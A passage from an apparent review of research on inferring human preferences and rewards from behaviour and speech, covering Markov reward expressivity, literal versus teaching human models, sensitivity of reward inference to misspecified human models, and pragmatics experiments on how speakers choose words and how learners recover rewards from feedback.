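Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no Markov reward function fits, whereas the difficulty so far has been that too many reward functions fit. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action taken and the next state, not on how the current state came about. They define a task as, for example, a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each state. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total reward and every other policy earns less.

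Many languages have a formal and a familiar word for "you". Suppose Anna and Ben must both use the same one, and the state records only whose turn it is. Anna's turns earn a total reward of a₁ if she is formal and a₂ if she is familiar, and Ben's earn b₁ and b₂. The acceptable combinations then earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, while the mixed ones earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. The two acceptable totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two mixed totals, so the acceptable combinations cannot both earn more than both mixed ones.

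In Abel and colleagues' own example, which has the same structure, an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. If an assistant saw some pairs of friends being formal and others being familiar, and looked for a Markov reward that made both optimal, it would conclude that mixing the two is fine.

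The problem disappears if the state also records which word the other person last used. A reward of 1 for each turn that matches that word then ranks consistent conversations above mixed ones. In general, enlarging the state works when it can hold the part of the history the rule depends on. The state could in principle hold the entire history, but Abel and colleagues set this possibility aside because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. Twenty turns with two choices each give more than a million histories, so a learner would rarely encounter the same state twice.

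A longer record of events doesn't help when the rule concerns something that never happens. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they earn the same total under every reward function. Yet people care about such differences. Someone might value a friend who would have kept their secret under pressure, even if no pressure ever came.

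These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists, but it requires knowing which policies are acceptable, which is what a value learner is trying to find out.

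### Mistaking one kind of speaker for another

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass, and it sees someone cross a park on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply crossing takes either route half the time, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement. With even starting odds, a robot that assumes the person is simply crossing becomes 2/3 confident that grass is forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain of it. That certainty is unfounded if the person wasn't teaching.

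Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer. They treat the two sides as players in a cooperative game, where both receive the same payoff, U(H, R), which depends on how the human behaves and how the robot responds. The players are:

- H₀, a literal human, who pursues the objective directly
- R₀, a literal robot, which responds to H₀ in the best possible way
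- H₁, a teaching human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does
- R₁, a robot that assumes teaching and responds to H₁ in the best possible way

Milli and Dragan prove that the payoffs always have the same ranking:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is at least as good as H₀ when the robot is R₀.
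- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A learner that takes a teaching human literally therefore never does worse than one that assumes a literal human is teaching. The result holds for any cooperative game, even if the human is irrational in many ways, as long as their attempts to teach don't make the outcome worse.

The theorem doesn't imply that robots should always be literal. Suppose the four payoffs, in order, are 10, 3, 2 and 1. If half of all people teach, a robot that assumes teaching averages 5.5 and a literal robot averages 2.5. The literal robot has the better worst case, 2 against 1, and how much that matters depends on the stakes. The theorem also requires a shared payoff. If a traveller hedges partly to spare a travel agent's feelings, the theorem applies only if the travel agent's payoff also includes those feelings.

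Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. The participants moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for points. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop back over safe tiles. The robots had to guess from the participants' routes which colours were safe.

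As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Even with people who were teaching, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, although the difference was not significant. It did beat the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real people who are trying to teach don't behave like the model. This was true even though Milli and Dragan had taken the model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these participants.

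One reason is that some people in the teaching group behaved literally. The teaching model described only 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model better described 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

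These participants communicated by moving around a grid, so the experiment doesn't show how literally to take speech. But it does suggest caution in inferring things from what people leave unsaid. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when they could have said "the expensive flight" may care about the airline, but their wording is good evidence of this only if they considered how the assistant would interpret it.

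### A better predictor can be a worse guide

The obvious repair is to give the robot a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed teaching with literal behaviour. It predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, yet the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They went on to prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at revealing what lies behind it. Their example involves two hidden causes and three possible observations, and it translates easily into nine travellers and their replies:

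| | "Yes" | Hedged reply | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing travellers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unwilling travellers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Both models describe the willing travellers correctly. Model A also has the right figures for unwilling travellers, who hedge 1/3 of the time and say "no" 2/3 of the time. Model B swaps these two figures. Model A is the better predictor, giving the nine replies four times the probability that Model B does.

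Only the hedged replies leave doubt about what the traveller wants. Starting from even odds, Model A gives a probability of 1/2 that a hedging traveller is unwilling, and Model B gives 2/3. Two of the three hedging travellers were unwilling, so Model B gives the three correct answers a joint probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.13, for Model A.

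The example depends on another mistake. Both models start from even odds, although two thirds of the travellers are unwilling, and Model B's error happens to offset this. With the correct starting odds, Model A would also be better at inference. This makes the result less paradoxical but just as relevant, since any real assistant will have several things slightly wrong at once.

### How far small errors spread

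A more accurate model can occasionally do harm, so we need to know whether greater accuracy usually helps. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations of people with various known biases, wrongly assuming noisy rationality damaged the inference much more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because a better one is too far off for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

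Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. However small an error we allow in the model, there is some possible person whose behaviour matches the model to within that error, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model's probabilities at precisely the actions that appear in the data, and they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

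Under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward increases, it never becomes more likely again. Hedging would be compatible with this if people hedged more and then less as a flight improved. It would violate the condition if people hedged about flights they hate and flights they quite like, but spoke plainly about those in between.

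Hong and colleagues also checked this with ten people playing a game called Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The experimenters trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation, and the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, although the reward had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad. The experimenters also moved the model directly towards the correct one, which researchers usually can't do.

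Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, and object to measuring errors by the numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves preferences the same, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but favour opposite actions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee that a small error about behaviour leads to a small error about what someone wants.

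It is hard to infer the preferences of a traveller who is nearly indifferent. With β at 1 and "no" as the only alternative, a traveller accepts a flight worth +0.01 to them 50.25% of the time, and one worth −0.01 to them 49.75% of the time. An error of about a quarter of a percentage point in the estimated acceptance rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference. That mistake could be serious, because the acceptance rate doesn't show how much the traveller cares. Behaviour in this model depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a traveller who cared a hundred times as much, but whose words reflected their preferences less reliably (β = 0.01), would accept equally often.

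Skalse and Abate note that assuming the wrong β never changes the inferred ranking, however wrong it is. Likewise, in the flight exchange, raising β from 1 to 3 made the assistant more confident without changing which answer it favoured. But Skalse and Abate can't rule out that even a very small error about how heavily people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, would put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated.

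The airline with late flights shows how a small error can do this. If the assistant believes that 10% of flights are late, it could add 1,000 to the reward for an on-time flight, subtract 9,000 from the reward for a late one, and expect these changes to cancel out on average. It would therefore have no reason, based on the traveller's behaviour, to leave them out. But if 11% of flights are late, the changes average −100 per flight, which is enough to outweigh everything else the assistant has learned.

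Skalse and Abate agree that forbidding such extravagant rewards from the start might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward function has to remain among those allowed. The choice of which rewards to allow probably explains much of their disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who looked at the same two kinds of error and found that inference deteriorated gradually. When the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the reward can't contain large amounts that cancel out. An assistant that has to learn what someone wants from their holidays or their old age can't restrict the possible rewards nearly as much.

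Both sets of results are about models that are nearly right, but mistaking a polite refusal for an acceptance is a much bigger error. In the flight example, it changes the probability that an unwilling traveller gives the hedged reply from 0.73 to 0.27, and even Hong and colleagues' bound gives little protection against an error that large. Reducing this error requires evidence of how people choose their words when they would rather say no.

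## Experiments on whether speakers choose words as the models predict

A speaker model is easiest to test when the experimenter knows exactly what the speaker means and which words could convey it. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, met both conditions by using sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. In this reference game, 206 people played the speaker. Each saw one object marked and bet on which of two words they would use for it. Another 263 people played the listener and bet on which object a speaker meant by a single word. Each person completed one trial online.

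Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which fits one object, or "blue", which fits two. In the RSA model, with α at 1 and equal costs, the probability of each true word is inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits, so this speaker says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", which each fit two objects, so they say "blue" half the time. A listener who hears "blue", and who thought both blue objects equally likely beforehand, should assign a 60% probability to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle.

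The speakers' average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 rather than fitting it to the data. To predict the listeners' bets, they also needed a prior, because some objects stand out more than others. They obtained it by asking 276 more people to bet on what a speaker meant by a word the participants didn't know. The correlation for listeners was 0.99, or 0.87 without the trivial cases in which the model's prediction was 0% or 100%.

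### Informative speakers, literal listeners

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, noticed that most of the original trials could not show whether listeners reason about speakers. In about a third of these trials the word fitted only one object, and in another 40% reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Sikos and colleagues therefore compared the RSA model with a literal listener, who keeps the objects that fit the word and chooses among them by how much each stands out.

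In their first experiment, with 3,374 people, the literal listener model did slightly better than the RSA model, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. Without the trivial cases, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. When the screen showed two blue boots and a blue mitt, 79% of listeners who read "blue" picked the mitt, which stood out, although a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt".

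The speakers were much closer to the theory, with a correlation of 0.93. But a correlation measures only whether predictions and choices rise and fall together, so it can hide errors. When the objects are a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, the model with α at 1 predicts that 2/3 of people who mean the mitt will say "mitt", but 94% did. Raising α to 4 would correct this. No value of α can explain why 68% of those who meant the blue boot said "boot" and only 32% said "blue", since both words fit two objects. Sikos and colleagues suggest that nouns are the more natural way to name a thing. A modeller can add a penalty for adjectives, but the preference has nothing to do with what the listener needs to know.

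If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener could apply Bayes' rule to the speakers' actual choices and infer that "blue" is 84% likely to mean the blue boot (0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06)). The table compares this with what listeners did in three experiments, with the blue boot standing for all sets of this type.

| Word | Chance that it means the blue boot, from speakers' choices | Listeners who chose it, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
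|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 84% | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| "boot" | 87% | 46% | 45% | 37% |

In the third experiment, Sikos and colleagues told participants that they had to work with a partner to disarm a bomb a villain had planted in their city. People found this version more engaging, but they were no better at working out what the partner meant. Across the three experiments, listeners showed signs of reasoning about the speaker in only two of 24 conditions, both with colour words. An adjective on its own may be unexpected enough to make people think harder.

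The literal listener's prior in this comparison already reflects some reasoning about speakers, because it comes from people's guesses about what a speaker would want to talk about. Participants also had only one trial and no chance to practise. Even so, the result is encouraging for value learning, which needs a model of speakers. It also suggests that an assistant could learn more from someone's words than people do, at least in games this simple.

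### An average that describes few people

Sikos and colleagues collected one answer per person, so they could study only averages. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) gave each person 66 trials and kept the data of 51 listeners and 50 speakers. The objects were robots and monsters with hats or scarves. Speakers could send one of four pictures, meaning "green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" or "blue hat", but had no picture for a robot or a scarf.

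In a simple trial, the listener might receive "red hat" and see a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The robot is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster". Listeners chose correctly in 77% of these trials and in 57% of harder ones. With two adjustable settings for each role, the RSA model's predictions correlated at 0.997 with the average choices of speakers and listeners.

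Several kinds of listener could be behind that average:

- A literal listener picks either of the two objects in red hats.
- A listener who imagines a speaker sending true pictures at random picks the robot, because "red hat" is the only true picture for the robot and one of two for the monster.
- An RSA listener, who imagines a speaker trying to be informative, also picks the robot.

The harder trials distinguish between the last two models. Suppose the listener receives "green monster" and sees one green monster in a red hat, another in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. Two of the pictures the speaker could send are true of each monster, so a listener who imagines a speaker choosing randomly between them can't tell which monster is meant. An informative speaker who meant the monster in the blue hat would have sent "blue hat", which is true only of that monster, so the RSA listener picks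 the monster in the red hat.

Franke and Degen estimated that only 14% of listeners were of the RSA type, while about 56% imagined a random speaker and 30% were literal. Degen notes that modellers usually treat the literal listener as a dummy component, without claiming that such people exist, but here they seem fairly common. Speakers were more uniform, and an estimated 84% chose words as the RSA model predicts. A statistical comparison favoured a model with 95% RSA speakers over one that left the mixture of types open, by about four to one. For listeners, it favoured the open mixture by more than ten billion to one.

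The differences between listeners look systematic. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, individuals in this experiment were fairly consistent within each type of trial, and either chose at about chance or picked the right object at least 75% of the time. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites similar variation in how people understand metaphors and indirect requests.

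Mayn's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, casts some doubt on the high scores. After the last trial, Mayn asked participants to explain their strategy and found that features of the robot and monster pictures let people answer correctly without reasoning about the speaker. The proportion of sophisticated listeners may therefore be even lower than Franke and Degen estimated. Using plainer shapes, Mayn found that people who were better at logical reasoning, and at working out what others think, did better in the game, but working memory made no difference.

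Mayn's listeners also adjusted to the speaker. They might infer an unstated meaning from an ambiguous message if the speaker was competent and cooperative, but take the same message literally from someone else. An assistant that applied one average speaker model to everybody couldn't make this adjustment, and could miss a lot. Suppose, as an extreme example, that half of all travellers hedge only when they want to refuse, and the other half only when they are content. The assistant could interpret a hedge with certainty if it knew which kind of traveller it was talking to, but would learn nothing from the hedge using the average model. Even if that model fitted the average perfectly, the assistant would have no sign that anything was wrong.

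### What speakers are trying to maximise

A model's good fit in a reference game also doesn't show whether the speaker aims to inform the listener or to improve the listener's choices. The game with points for colours and shapes, which Sumers and colleagues call signalling bandits, can distinguish these aims, but the researchers had tried it only on simulated speakers.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested people in a new signalling game that likewise separates a message's truth from its usefulness (*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*). In the first of two experiments, participants considered both what the listener would believe and what they would do. In the second, truth and usefulness conflicted, and people traded one off against the other by degrees instead of always putting the same one first. This rules out a speaker model with only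 one of the two aims. An assistant therefore needs some idea of how this traveller makes the trade-off before it takes "I can't do mornings" as a plain fact or dismisses it as a tactic.

Participants in these games know they are playing a game. For *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) instead approached strangers in public places in France and asked for the time. Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will often say "3:10", which is slightly false but easier to take in and just as useful for most purposes. Exact answers would be multiples of five minutes 20% of the time anyway, so the experimenters estimated the percentage of people who round by taking the percentage of answers that were multiples of five, subtracting 20 and dividing by 0.8.

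The first experiment tested whether people round the time to save themselves effort. Rounding takes extra work with a digital watch, because the wearer could read out the display. An estimated 57% of people with digital watches still rounded, compared with 97% of those with analogue ones. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that speakers rounded to save the listener effort, although the digital result could also reflect a habit of telling the time to the nearest five minutes.

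Habit is a weaker explanation of the other two experiments, in which everyone had an analogue watch. When the experimenter held out a watch and said it was going wrong, an estimated 49% of people rounded the time, compared with an estimated 94% when the experimenter only asked the time. In the last experiment, the experimenter mentioned an appointment. Only one of the 40 people who gave a time more than 15 minutes before the appointment gave one that wasn't a multiple of five, compared with 12 of the 59 who gave a time closer to it. The effect is modest, but nobody had asked these people to be precise, and they seem to have worked out for themselves that the exact minute mattered.

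### Being kind and looking kind

Yoon and colleagues tested their three-goal model of politeness on 202 people online. In a typical scenario, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Participants learned how good Ann thought it was, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or do both. They then chose what Ann would say from eight sentences, which combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

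When the poem deserved no hearts and Ann wanted to be both accurate and kind, people strongly favoured replies such as "It wasn't terrible". This is literally false, because the poem was terrible. The model can still allow the reply because truth in the model is a matter of degree. Yoon and colleagues estimated these degrees partly from the judgements of 51 other people.

A model in which Ann only tries to inform explained 83% of the variance in people's choices. Adding kindness raised this to 92%, and adding her wish to come across well raised it to 97%. These percentages make all the models look better than they are, because many replies were so unsuitable that any sensible model would predict that almost nobody would choose them. The Bayes factors, which penalise flexibility, are more informative, and they favoured the full model over the next best by at least 50,000 to one. Only the full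 model predicted the strong preference for replies like "It wasn't terrible". Yoon and colleagues had developed the model on similar experiments, but they registered it and their method of comparison before collecting these data.

The estimated weights give less reason to think that we can infer a speaker's motives. The next table shows two of the models' estimates of how much weight Ann gives to Bob's feelings.

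| What participants were told Ann wanted | Weight on kindness, if she can only inform or be kind | Weight on kindness, if she may also want to look good |
|---|---|---|
| To give accurate feedback | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| To make Bob feel good | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| To do both | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The weights in each model add up to 1, so adding a goal leaves less weight for the others. But kindness also falls relative to informing. When Ann wants to do both, kindness has 85% as much weight as informing Bob in the simpler model and about 31% as much in the full model. The simpler model fits quite well, but someone who relied on it would conclude that Ann cares far more about Bob's feelings than the full model implies. In the full model, her wish to come across well has the largest weight in all three conditions, even though the instructions never mentioned it.

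### What the experimenter decides in advance

These experiments can show that word choice responds to alternatives and aims, because the experimenter can change one of them and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible when observing ordinary talk. Adding a green boot to the screen or mentioning an appointment changes what people say, and the changes are gradual, as the models predict.

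This control means that the experimenter has already made most of the choices a real speaker faces. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that Ann could have said "It's hard to write a good poem", or many other things, if the menus had allowed it. Participants also predicted what Ann would say rather than speaking to Bob themselves, so their answers may reflect beliefs about how polite people talk as much as how they would talk in her place.

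Suppose an experimenter turned the flight exchange into a study of this kind, where participants choose a reply for a traveller who wants to be honest and polite, from a short menu that includes "It could work" and "It couldn't work". The results might show very accurately how people trade honesty against politeness. But participants could not pause, begin with "well", or give the assistant a chance to suggest a later flight before refusing. If there is a norm of delaying refusals, they would have no way to follow it, and a model without the norm could fit their choices perfectly.

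Even the strangers in France were answering a question, and people are expected to answer when asked. Van der Henst and colleagues could therefore measure how exact the answers were without explaining why people answered at all. Their study used real speech, unlike the laboratory games, but none of these experiments asked speakers to express a preference of their own. Speakers described an object or somebody else's poem, or gave the time, so the results can support a speaker model without showing that anyone can use it to infer what a speaker wants.

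## Experiments on recovering rewards from what people say

FlightPref, the booking game mentioned earlier, tests whether a listener can infer what a speaker wants. Lin and colleagues gave one player, the customer, random weights for eight features of a flight, such as airline, price and number of stops. The other player, the assistant, couldn't see the weights. Both players saw three flights, and the customer typed a message describing the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one the customer would want or ask for another message. Both players gained points for a right guess and lost points for a wrong one.

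The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some customers singled out one flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others stated a general preference ("anything but american"). Many did some of both, as in "one stop that is short".

### Pointing and describing

Lin and colleagues' speaker model mixes these two ways of talking. In slightly simplified notation,

P(u | r, M) = λ × P_point(u | r, M) + (1 − λ) × P_describe(u | r),

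where u is the utterance, r is the customer's reward function and M is the set of flights on the screen. A pointing speaker chooses words that would lead a listener to the best flight in M. A describing speaker chooses words that fit their tastes, whatever is on the screen. The weight λ measures how short-sighted the speaker is, and Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5.

For example, suppose the only JetBlue flight on the screen is also the only non-stop one, and the customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" (the figures here are invented). A customer who cares about the airline and one who cares about avoiding stops both want this flight. "The JetBlue flight" and "the non-stop flight" both identify it, so when pointing, either customer says "JetBlue" half the time. When describing, the first says "JetBlue" 90% of the time and the second 10%. Suppose the listener starts from even odds. A listener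 who assumes the customer is pointing learns nothing about which customer this is. One who assumes the customer is describing becomes 90% sure that the customer cares about the airline, and one who assumes an equal mixture of the two becomes 70% sure.

The researchers then used the inferred weights to pick the customer's best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The mixture was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model that assumed only pointing and 57.8% for one that assumed only describing. A system given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%.

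Most of the useful information was therefore in the descriptions, and considering which flight the customer meant added only 1.3 points. Doing so helped more in longer games, where customers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new choice of flight gave some information about every feature.

A system that always picked the better of the two simpler models in each round would have scored 62.9%. But it is hard to tell from the words alone which model to pick. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be identifying the flight. Another source of error was the part of the model that worked out which flight a customer meant, which was right only 74% of the time.

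The study's task was easier than learning from real bookings in two ways. Lin and colleagues tested their models on the 91 highest-scoring games, where the players had understood each other best. They also trained the describing part of the model on utterances paired with the weights they had assigned. An airline has plenty of customer messages but no record of what each customer really wanted, so it couldn't train a model this way.

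### Advice for one patch or for many

The mushroom example in the first section comes from an experiment in which Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as foraging guides. Each tourist visits a patch with three mushrooms, which the guide can see, and may then visit other patches alone. The number of patches is called the horizon, H. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and pattern values. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0.

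The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "green is worth +2". A literal tourist who receives an instruction follows it if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. In the model, the guide chooses words by their utility,

U(u) = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward,

where the present reward is what the tourist can expect in the visible patch, and the future reward is the average over all 84 possible patches.

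In a patch with a spotted red mushroom worth 1 and two blue ones worth −2 and −3, a tourist told to take the spotted red one earns 1. The same instruction yields only 0.25 in an average patch, because two thirds of patches don't contain that mushroom. The description "Green is worth +2" doesn't help in the first patch, so the tourist picks at random and averages −1.33, but it yields about 1.28 in an average patch. The instruction is clearly better if the tourist visits only the first patch, but over four patches its utility is 0.44 and the description's is 0.63.

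People behaved broadly as this predicts. Sumers and colleagues kept data from 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. The participants chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when the tourist had two or four, and 93 used both.

A listener can use this pattern to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly of the visible patch, so it is weaker evidence of what the guide values in general. A description suggests that the guide had later patches in mind. The researchers compared listeners who assumed a fixed horizon, were told the true one, or inferred the horizon and the rewards together. They also used each listener's conclusions as the starting point for a learner that then made 25 choices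 itself. The last column of the table gives the reward this learner lost compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

| How the listener treats the advice | Average reward in future patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes it literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
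| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A tourist who always took the best mushroom would average 1.75, and a single piece of advice got the best listener a little over halfway to that score. Inferring the horizon raised the average by about 0.01 compared with knowing it, which would not be expected if people followed the model exactly. Some guides presumably gave short-sighted advice to tourists with a long trip ahead, and a listener who inferred the horizon from their words could allow for that. This small advantage reversed when the learner then chose for itself. Guessing the wrong horizon lowered the average by more, but even listeners who did this beat the literal one.

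Nearly all of the benefit came from instructions. Reasoning about the guide raised future reward by 0.42 per instruction and lowered it by 0.07 per description, compared with taking the words literally.

### The exaggerations people didn't use

The loss on descriptions is probably related to honesty. The model's guide often exaggerates to help the tourist, as the simulated speakers did in the earlier game with points for colours and shapes. If a patch has one spotted mushroom and two plain ones, a literal tourist who hears "spotted is worth +1" takes the spotted one 91% of the time under the model's settings, compared with 99.5% if the guide says +2.

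The participants almost always told the truth instead. The listener in the experiment didn't account for this. It treated "+1" as something a guide might say when the real value was +2, so it gave true statements too little weight. Sumers and colleagues conclude that a model giving some weight to truthfulness would support stronger inferences.

It is less clear why people were truthful. They may care about accuracy for its own sake, which would fit the later experiment in which people traded off truth against usefulness. But they never saw what the tourists did with their advice, so they may not have realised that exaggeration would help. The instructions also called descriptions "teaching", which might have encouraged people to be accurate.

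Whatever the reason, the speaker model made the listener worse at interpreting more than half of the utterances, even though it got the general pattern right, including the shift from instructions to descriptions. Inferring values from speech could go wrong in the same way. If a traveller says that a 7 a.m. start is "a bit early", an assistant that expects people to say whatever gets them the best flight may conclude that the traveller is overstating a mild dislike, while one that expects politeness may conclude that they are understating a strong one.

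### Feedback in people's own words

The mushroom guides had to choose from a menu, but in an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people type anything they liked. They recruited 104 pairs, each with a learner and a teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. The teacher, who could see how much each shape was worth, then sent the learner messages. Each pair played ten rounds, with a bonus that depended on the learner's score.

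The researchers sorted the feedback into three types, and some rounds contained more than one. Evaluations, such as "good job", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%. Instructions about what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in only 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to evaluations as the learner improved.

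Instructions made up 43% of the advice in the mushroom experiment. They were probably rarer here because specifying the best combination of shapes takes many words, while guides in the mushroom experiment could pick a single mushroom from a menu. How people express their preferences therefore depends on what is easy to say in the task, so a speaker model fitted to one task may not work in another.

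To learn from this feedback, the researchers' program first measured how positive or negative each message was. It then worked out what the message was about, which is the grounding step. "Good job" is about everything the learner has just collected, while "pink squares are great" is about pink squares only. Write s for the sentiment, f for the features the message concerns and w for the teacher's weights. The program assumes that

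s = f · w + noise,

so the sentiment is roughly the total weight of those features. If a learner collects a pink square and a yellow circle and hears "good job", both get some of the credit. After many messages, the program can work out which of them the teacher likes.

Another version of the program added two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher mentioned something without clear sentiment, as in "pink circles", the program treated this as mild approval. If a teacher left a feature out, the program treated that feature as not worth collecting. With new human teachers, the version with these assumptions earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% without them. A neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they could see their scores, which gave them extra information about what the shapes were worth.

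Two simple assumptions about speakers closed most of the gap with people, but they work because of how people talk in this game. Treating a neutral mention as approval makes sense when the teacher has every reason to name what is valuable and no reason to soften a criticism. In the flight exchange, the traveller mentions that the flight is early without much obvious feeling. If the program found no clear sentiment in that reply, it would conclude that the traveller likes early flights.

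### Praise as a message

The sentiment formula also assumes that praise measures how good something was. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) give reason to doubt this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They asked whether people use praise and punishment as incentives for a learner who wants to maximise reward, or as signals to a learner who is trying to work out what the teacher wants.

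Rewards look the same as signals and as incentives in most situations, but a signal can be a bad incentive. Say you want a dog to walk four steps along a path and into the house, and you give it a treat for every step in the right direction. A dog that understands the treats as signals walks straight in and collects four. A dog that wants as many treats as possible and can take ten steps might take three of them backwards and collect seven treats. With no limit on steps, it may never go in. To train this second dog, you would have to stop rewarding the steps along the way or punish it enough for turning back.

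In the first experiment, 39 people watched virtual dogs each take one step, and responded to each step on a scale that ran from an electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could exploit by walking in circles. Results were similar when the scale included only physical responses (36 of 40 people) or only verbal ones (35 of 40), so the pattern isn't specific to verbal feedback.

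A single step gives people no chance to notice a problem, so Ho and colleagues had 180 people train a dog, controlled by one of six learning programs, over ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised reward and two treated feedback as a signal. The dogs learned to stay on the path under all six programs. But only the dogs that treated feedback as a signal learned consistently to go into the house, because the reward-maximising dogs kept collecting rewards along the way, and their trainers did not respond by cutting those rewards. In a separate experiment, people gradually reduced rewards for a dog that performed perfectly day after day, but not to zero.

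Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using praise and punishment to communicate. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, a later study that used some of the same methods, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it sends a clear message.

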